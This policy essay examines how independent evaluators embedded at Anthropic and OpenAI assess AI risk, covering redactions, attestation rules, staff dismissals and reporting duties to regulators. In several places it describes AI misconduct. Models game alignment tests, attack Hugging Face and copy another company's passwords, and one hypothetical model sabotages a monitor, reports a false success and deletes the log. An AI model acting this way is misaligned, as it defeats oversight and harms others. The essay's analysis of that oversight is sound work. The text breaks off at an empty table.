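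In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that the public needs the evidence itself. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them.

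This is a strong objection to relying on conclusions alone. If experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, they need to see it, and a trusted evaluator's verdict can't settle the matter. Anthropic replies that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. That justifies some redactions, but each one makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning.

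### The two sets of agreements

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, also includes the announcement's main terms.

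OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Apollo Research also published its main conditions, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work with METR and Goodfire.

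| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
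| Who sets the questions | METR makes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Each assessor has an agreed topic; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Right to publish | METR can publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo plans two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; Goodfire will publish some lessons |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and model architecture | Confidential information for Apollo; intellectual property and other nonpublic information for Transluce |
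| Use of staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence before publishing what staff say |
| Payment | METR says it takes no compensation for its evaluations | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs; METR's policy is the same as at Anthropic |
| Urgent notice to a government or the public | Reporting incidents is part of the pledged role, but there is no clear public evidence of a deadline or a government recipient | Transluce can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; its published terms include no urgent route to a government or the public |

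The OpenAI agreements differ considerably from one another. Six Apollo employees will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's version of the plan, as Mowshowitz quotes it, turns this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit it.
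3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, and records of suspicious behavior that its monitors had flagged. Checking the third claim could reveal incidents that OpenAI had missed. But Apollo may struggle to show that subversion never happened, since its access is limited and a model that hid its actions well might leave little trace.

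METR's first assessment covers misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can choose what to investigate and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but only within that run and under the access terms it has agreed with OpenAI. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, had only preliminary agreement in November.

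Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many past transcripts, and run some of their own tests.

Goodfire's researchers will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but Goodfire's presence at OpenAI shouldn't reassure outsiders as much as a report from an evaluator whose main job is to inform the public.

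### What the evaluators can publish

Both companies gave up some control over publication. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 required an evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything. In the new pilot, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo says OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

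OpenAI can still have important evidence redacted, and Apollo acknowledges that this may include evidence behind its conclusions. For example, Apollo might report that training had probably rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, but have to leave out the description of the training that other researchers would need to judge that conclusion.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same tendency in another internal prototype, it would have to leave the result out of its public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, would receive the complete findings, but Hugging Face would not be told. Apollo's plans are better on this point, since one of its two reports will cover how models behave when OpenAI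 uses them internally.

Anthropic's redaction categories look narrower, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. But even a short list could cover important facts about an incident. Companies often have lawyers supervise investigations of security breaches, which can make some of the communications privileged. A change that lets a model reason without writing anything down would count as model architecture, and would make the model much harder to monitor. METR could say it disagreed with such a redaction, but the public still wouldn't have the information.

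The narrow categories also evidently did not apply to all of METR's work at Anthropic, since its November reports describe a right to redact any nonpublic information.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. METR had used attestation in 2025 as a list of questions for the developer, whereas under this rule it helps determine what Apollo can publish.

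Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that colleagues turned off a monitor for a weekend during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or search the monitoring records for a gap. If either confirmed the engineer's account, Apollo could publish it, subject to redaction. If OpenAI refused and the records were inconclusive, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to a claim about its monitoring, but presumably couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

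The rule has some advantages. Employees can misremember events or know only part of what happened, and an evaluator shouldn't publish a rumor as a finding. A formal statement also makes the company responsible for the answer. If OpenAI made a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk, it could violate California's SB 53. Under the rule, Apollo can still use an unconfirmed remark to decide what to investigate next.

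But requesting an attestation shows OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who had mentioned it, and employees who expect this may say less. Apollo could reduce the risk by looking for records first, or by asking about the monitor as one item in a long list.

Refusals will also be hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline to attest to a statement because it is false, because nobody can confirm it, or because it is true and embarrassing. A full count of the statements OpenAI attested to and declined would be more useful than a single refusal. If OpenAI had attested to 18 of 20 statements and declined two about gaps in monitoring, readers would have good reason to ask about the gaps. Transluce similarly plans to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

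OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to by approving certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. That should work for ordinary fact-finding, but it is much less suitable for an employee who wants to warn Apollo in confidence about a manager's decision.

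Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR like colleagues who work on alignment risks, which should make METR more likely to hear about problems early. An engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely may mention it to an evaluator working nearby well before filing an incident report.

### Urgent warnings

Amodei's pledge included reporting incidents, but the known terms of both sets of agreements deal mainly with access and publication. None of them clearly gives an evaluator the right to alert a government or an attacked company without the developer's permission, or sets a deadline for doing so.

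Suppose that in early January a Transluce researcher reads a transcript in which an internal-only model copies another company's passwords to an outside server. She can tell her contact at OpenAI that day. If OpenAI does nothing, Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. Transluce describes this route mainly as a way to resolve disagreements over access, redactions and other conditions. Neither the published route nor the report at the end of the pilot would let Transluce warn the company whose passwords the model copied.

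OpenAI's announcement includes rules on "responsible disclosure periods". Such periods usually delay publication, as in software security. That delay would be harmful if it also kept an attacked company from replacing its passwords.

METR is probably in a stronger position at Anthropic, because the company has promised not to veto METR's reports on incidents. In an emergency, METR could write a short public notice that omits anything Anthropic is entitled to redact. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how long Anthropic could take to review the text. A clause allowing the evaluator to tell an attacked company within 24 hours when and how it was attacked, and which accounts were affected, would solve most of the problem without revealing anything about how the developer trains its models.

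### The case for working inside a developer

Apollo Research makes the main argument for embedding evaluators inside developers. Until recently, evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo points out that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than usual. An outsider who sees only the test may mistake this for good alignment. An evaluator inside the company can compare the model's behavior in the test with records of its ordinary work, where it may have had less reason to suspect it was being checked.

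The events of the summer support Apollo's argument. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's internal messages might have learned of the agents' unauthorized message board in May and alerted the company's leaders weeks before the attack.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are especially useful when the underlying evidence is secret, because a second evaluator with access can rerun them to check the results.

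### Access narrower than the companies promised

Critics of OpenAI's program mostly accept the case for embedding but say the assessors are not embedded enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

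Former OpenAI safety researchers also considered the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. He welcomes the program because OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners for valuable investigations, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, also said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

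Ahmad may well be right about the depth of the access, since few outsiders have been able to study a leading company's largest training run. But Altman promised broad access, and a narrow assignment makes unexpected discoveries less likely. An employee can follow a strange message from one team to another, but an assessor who needs OpenAI's approval for each new source has to explain why she wants it, which is hard when she doesn't yet know what she will find. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but the pilot is still narrower than what Altman promised.

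### Permission that the companies control

Both companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and no law requires them to continue. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. OpenAI has good reason to screen people for security risks and conflicts of interest. But a company that can choose its reviewers and end the arrangement has considerable influence over them, even if it never threatens to use that influence.

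Unlike the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, who work for a government that can require banks to cooperate, METR has no authority to make Anthropic cooperate. If Anthropic withholds information, METR's main protection is publishing its objections.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal or other legislation on frontier AI, which suggests that Amodei recognizes the limits of voluntary access. A law could require developers to cooperate, which would reduce the risk of evaluators losing access after a critical report. Its effect on their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them.

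### Social and financial closeness

Evaluators who share an office with developers may come to like them, depend on their help, and hope to work for them later. METR has already acknowledged that its relationships with companies influenced the design of its earlier pilot and its decisions about redactions.

There are also older ties. In 2022, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Readers can reasonably expect to know about such connections when METR assesses Anthropic, though they don't show that anyone influenced METR's findings. METR has since publicly criticized Anthropic's safety evidence.

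Financial ties create a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI raises similar questions. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire could still hope for a later offer.

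OpenAI's program has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, and Transluce declines payment. Transluce's final report will also use the AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. These measures deal better with financial conflicts than with social ones, because even if an evaluator refuses a developer's money, its staff will still need the goodwill of the people whose work they are judging. Rotating the evaluators might help, although new ones would take time to learn where to look. A second team that had not worked inside the company could also review the evidence, if the developer let it see the unredacted version.

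## October to December 2026: disputes over redaction and staff who talk to evaluators

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company objected to the way he had communicated with METR. The dismissals may limit what staff are willing to tell evaluators.

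### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to the end of October, and did roughly the work of two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

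METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. Most but not all of the METR team agreed with it.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. METR estimated that AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analyzing the data give quite different answers.

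| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent confidence interval) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of method | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Not published in the summaries |

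The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

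### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (methods that get more from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Those details matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether METR overlooked one.

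Some of the weakest evidence remained in the report, including informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Mowshowitz plausibly infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts might still have disagreed after reading all of it.

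METR's access corrected one misleading impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the version METR read was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was defensible, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not know how close the estimate was to two.

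In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility nearly four months later. A threshold like this could be a useful trigger for notifying a government, but uncertain measurement would make it easy for a developer to conclude that it had not quite reached it.

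Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Outsiders know about the check only because METR disclosed its cancellation.

METR disclosed a conflict of interest as well. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Such disclosures are especially important when readers have to trust an evaluator's judgment about evidence they can't see.

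### Parliament's request for the missing evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Among other things, he asked about the basis for the redactions.

On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

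White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misunderstood the company's data, but it doesn't help the committee judge whether METR and Anthropic made the same mistake in interpreting the data.

Commons committees can order people in the UK to hand over documents, but they have little power to punish a refusal. The House last fined anyone in 1666. A committee also can't compel a company or witness abroad, and both Anthropic and METR are based in California. Byrne's committee could formally order Anthropic's British staff to hand over the documents, but they may not have them.

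A committee investigating Facebook had more success in 2018, when it obtained the company's internal documents from an American software executive who was visiting London. His company was suing Facebook, and a California court had sealed the documents. The committee published many of them anyway. The case shows that a committee can get a foreign company's secrets if someone who has them is in the country, but it also gives companies reason to fear that a committee will publish whatever it receives.

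The US Congress has stronger powers over companies in California. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A nondisclosure agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena, so a committee could also demand METR's copy. But until lawmakers issue an enforceable order, they have no more right to an evaluator's full findings than any other reader.

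Anthropic's position may become harder to maintain if Amodei gets the laws he wants. White's letter cites Amodei's proposal for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A government could enforce that limit only if someone working for it could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from Parliament.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

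The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

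OpenAI has not said publicly what any of them shared. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on handling information, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. On October 9, OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and violated clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

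The researchers gave three different reasons for their firings. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Only Korbak has publicly said that the reason he was given involved METR, so it would be wrong to say OpenAI fired all three for talking to that evaluator.

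Korbak, Wang and Balesni had denied wrongdoing the day before in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which TechCrunch reported on October 8. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he had made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

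Wang had received access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three also denied giving The Information the material for an article about a model design that might be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers describe policies that were still changing. OpenAI could partly resolve the disagreement by publishing the rules that applied to the investigation, probably without revealing what anyone had shared.

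### The warning of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until recently. They feared OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

There is little independent evidence on how OpenAI's staff reacted, and the three have an interest in how others see their dismissal. At least some employees had been willing to take a public position before the firings. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition on pacing AI development. But signing didn't require them to discuss confidential information with an evaluator, so the petition is weak evidence of whether they would.

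The warning is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. If employees don't know which conversations broke the rules, cautious ones will avoid any that might break them. Evaluators would then hear less about odd behavior that staff noticed but didn't formally record.

OpenAI kept working with METR, and on November 16 it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. The assessors' access was narrower than Altman had promised in September, but there is no clear public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

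### When an authorized conversation becomes a leak

Many useful conversations between staff and evaluators fall between a clear leak, such as giving confidential files to a journalist without permission, and a clearly authorized disclosure, such as giving METR the transcripts that OpenAI has agreed to provide. This is because someone may have permission to talk to an evaluator without having permission to answer every question.

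Suppose an evaluator is investigating an attack that took place in July, under an agreement that covers only events from late June onward. She asks an engineer whether the agents had behaved strangely before then, and he describes an incident in May. His answer may be essential to understanding the attack, but the agreement doesn't cover it. The risk of public disclosure is small because the developer can still keep the information out of the evaluator's report. But the engineer could lose his job if company policy limits him to the agreed questions.

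Whistleblower law may not protect an employee who talks to an external evaluator. California's SB 53, for example, covers certain reports to public authorities and within the company, but doesn't list external evaluators as recipients.

A written rule could make such cases much easier. It could allow staff to share anything relevant to an assessment except a short list of subjects, such as customers' data or unreleased designs. It could also name someone who must answer questions about borderline cases within a day, and let staff tell the evaluator about a danger to outsiders without waiting for that answer. The rule would also make it easier for the developer to prove a deliberate breach.

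Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo partly do this by approving certain employees in advance. This gives those employees more certainty but could make others more reluctant to talk.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra works at METR, but she wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, six weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic. She argues that investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on difficult questions of interpretation.

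She expects three benefits. Developers would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy them, which rarely happens privately because sharing details with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They stand to suffer from a loss of control over AI but would gain much less than developers' employees from moving fast. Finally, outsiders could judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly one.

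Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, and she thought a careful reader could still interpret it about as well as she could. METR's November report on Anthropic doesn't meet this standard. Brinsa quotes METR's own statement that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

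### The developers' case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. But he defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and could help rival developers speed up, according to Brinsa.

This argument is stronger for research on AI acceleration than for most other subjects. Cotra wants competitors to copy what they read, which makes sense when they read about a better way to monitor agents. If they copied the training methods behind Anthropic's fastest gains, the whole industry might speed up, which Amodei says he wants to prevent. Even someone with no interest in Anthropic's profits could reasonably want to keep those methods secret.

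But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which purpose justified a given redaction. The argument also supports some redactions better than others. A description of a training method could let a competitor reproduce it. An estimate of the overall rate of algorithmic progress would reveal much less, although it might encourage a competitor to invest more in similar research. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

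Developers also withhold evidence to prevent misuse, which is a strong reason to redact a jailbreak that still works or instructions for making a pathogen. But the reason Anthropic gave METR concerned other developers, and White's letter to Parliament didn't mention misuse either. The risk of misuse therefore does little to justify these redactions.

Cotra's argument is stronger for evidence about incidents and safeguards, where wider knowledge can make other companies' models safer, while Anthropic's is stronger for the details of its training methods. Forecasts, bottlenecks and rates of progress are harder to classify, because they could help both competitors plan their research and governments decide how urgently to act.

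### Ways to let more people check the evidence

METR's table of withheld evidence is already a partial compromise, but it would be more useful if it showed how much each kind of evidence had changed METR's estimate. For example, METR might report that the public evidence alone suggested a factor of 1.6 and that the private evidence raised its estimate to 2. Readers would then know how much of the conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see. This wouldn't always be possible, since METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

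A second reviewer could judge the redactions. METR did this in 2025, when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and commented on the company's cuts. METR is less suited to judging cuts to its own report when it wants to keep its access. UK AISI or another qualified body could read both versions and publish an opinion on whether each cut met the agreed grounds. The reviewer would need to know the field well enough to recognize which supposed secrets competitors already knew, and could not work for any of them. Its terms should also let it ask about checks the developer canceled. Otherwise, it would see only the evidence the developer let the evaluator collect.

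For a legislature, a supervised reading room may be the most practical option. Members of the European Parliament read draft texts of a planned trade agreement with the United States in guarded rooms, without their phones. In lawsuits over software, courts often let the other side's experts inspect source code on a computer with no network connection. Byrne's committee could send a few members and a technical adviser to read METR's full report, then tell their colleagues whether the evidence supported its conclusions. White did not offer such a visit. A visit would carry a risk for Anthropic, because parliamentary privilege protects members who reveal secrets in a debate.

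None of these arrangements would let scientists in general examine the evidence, but time limits on redactions might. An agreement could require the developer to justify each cut again after a year and publish anything no longer sensitive, for example because competitors had discovered the same training methods. The evidence would come too late to guide decisions about the current models, but scientists could judge whether METR had interpreted it well, and therefore how far to trust METR's next report.

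## Whether evaluators should report directly to regulators

A British parliamentary committee had to ask Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report, because no law required METR to show that evidence to a government. Lawmakers could change this by requiring evaluators to report some findings directly to a regulator. Nobody has yet passed such a law for AI models in general use, but governments have a few other ways to learn what evaluators know. Financial auditors have had direct reporting duties for decades.

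### What governments can already learn

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to wait for anyone to report the result. CAISI in the United States and the UK's AISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such an arrangement working well. In the summer of 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Over the same months, UK AISI tested OpenAI's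 safeguards against biological misuse, sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and met its staff about once a week.

In these cases the developer and the institute wanted the same thing, but the institute can do much less when they disagree. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of harmful request) after six hours of testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release for this testing, and UK AISI is not a regulator and can't order a company to do anything.

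An institute's independence also matters to anyone who might send it confidential information. The US center, which by November had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. But the White House recently had the center's officials report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An evaluator who warned the center about a model could not assume that technical staff alone would decide what to do. A firmer legal basis might help, and in June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

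The EU has stronger powers. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. The AI Office can then demand information from the developer or, under Article 92, evaluate the model. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses.

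Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts work for the Commission, so they don't need anyone's permission to report their findings to it. But they must be independent of every AI developer, which could rule out people who test models under contract to a developer.

An ordinary evaluator can't issue a qualified alert and would have to persuade the panel to send one, but its nondisclosure agreement might forbid it to show the panel any evidence. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so these powers may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

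### What financial auditors must report

Auditors have a conflict of interest that AI evaluators would recognize, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. In 1995, Congress responded to this problem by adding section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. It sets out a sequence of steps for an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act, such as invented sales:

1. The auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
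2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign as a result.
3. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its own report. It still has to do so if it resigns.

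Private parties cannot sue an auditor over what it says in these reports, and the SEC can penalize an auditor that willfully fails to make one.

Companies and auditors have seldom reached the step of reporting to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, counted only about 30 reports between 1996 and 2003. The low count could mean that the threat of a report persuaded most companies to act earlier, or that the conditions in the second step are so demanding that auditors could nearly always find a reason not to report.

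Britain's Banking Act 1987 let a bank's auditors report concerns to the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality, but didn't require them to. In 1991, regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International after a huge fraud. Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry recommended making such reporting a duty, and the government did so in 1994.

The auditor of a British financial firm must tell the firm's supervisor if it reasonably believes that the firm may have broken the rules in a way that could be material to the supervisor, or may be unable to stay in business. An auditor who passes on relevant information in good faith doesn't breach any duty to the client, even if the law didn't require the report. The rules set no deadline in hours or days, but auditing standards call for a prompt report. If the auditor no longer trusts the firm's directors, the standards call for going to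 the supervisor without telling the directors first.

A listed company must have its accounts audited, so it can't avoid section 10A by doing without an auditor. If it replaces a difficult one, it has to disclose the change, and the new auditor has the same duty. By contrast, an American AI developer can stop inviting evaluators in, at least until Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028. Auditors also look for violations of established rules, whereas an AI evaluator may find something alarming that breaks no law.

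### One finding under four rules

Lawmakers could choose among four basic designs. Evaluators could report only to the developer. They could report to the developer first, and to a regulator if the developer hasn't acted by a deadline. The law could require them to report to both at once. Or they could have a right, but no duty, to tell the regulator.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A nonprofit evaluator is testing a model that the developer already uses internally and plans to release in three weeks. The evaluator asks the model to repair a program that monitors other AI agents, and gives the model a reason to make the monitor fail. In one run, the model plants a fault that makes the monitor skip some of its records, reports a successful repair, and then deletes the log entry that would have exposed the fault.

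By Wednesday, the evaluator has run the test 200 times and seen this behavior in six runs, a rate of 3 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 1.4 to 6.4 percent). The evaluator tells the developer that afternoon. On Friday, the developer replies that the test was artificial and that it will keep using the model. The second design below gives the developer five business days to act, and its last steps are taken from section 10A.

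| Day | Developer only | Developer first | Both at once | Right but no duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
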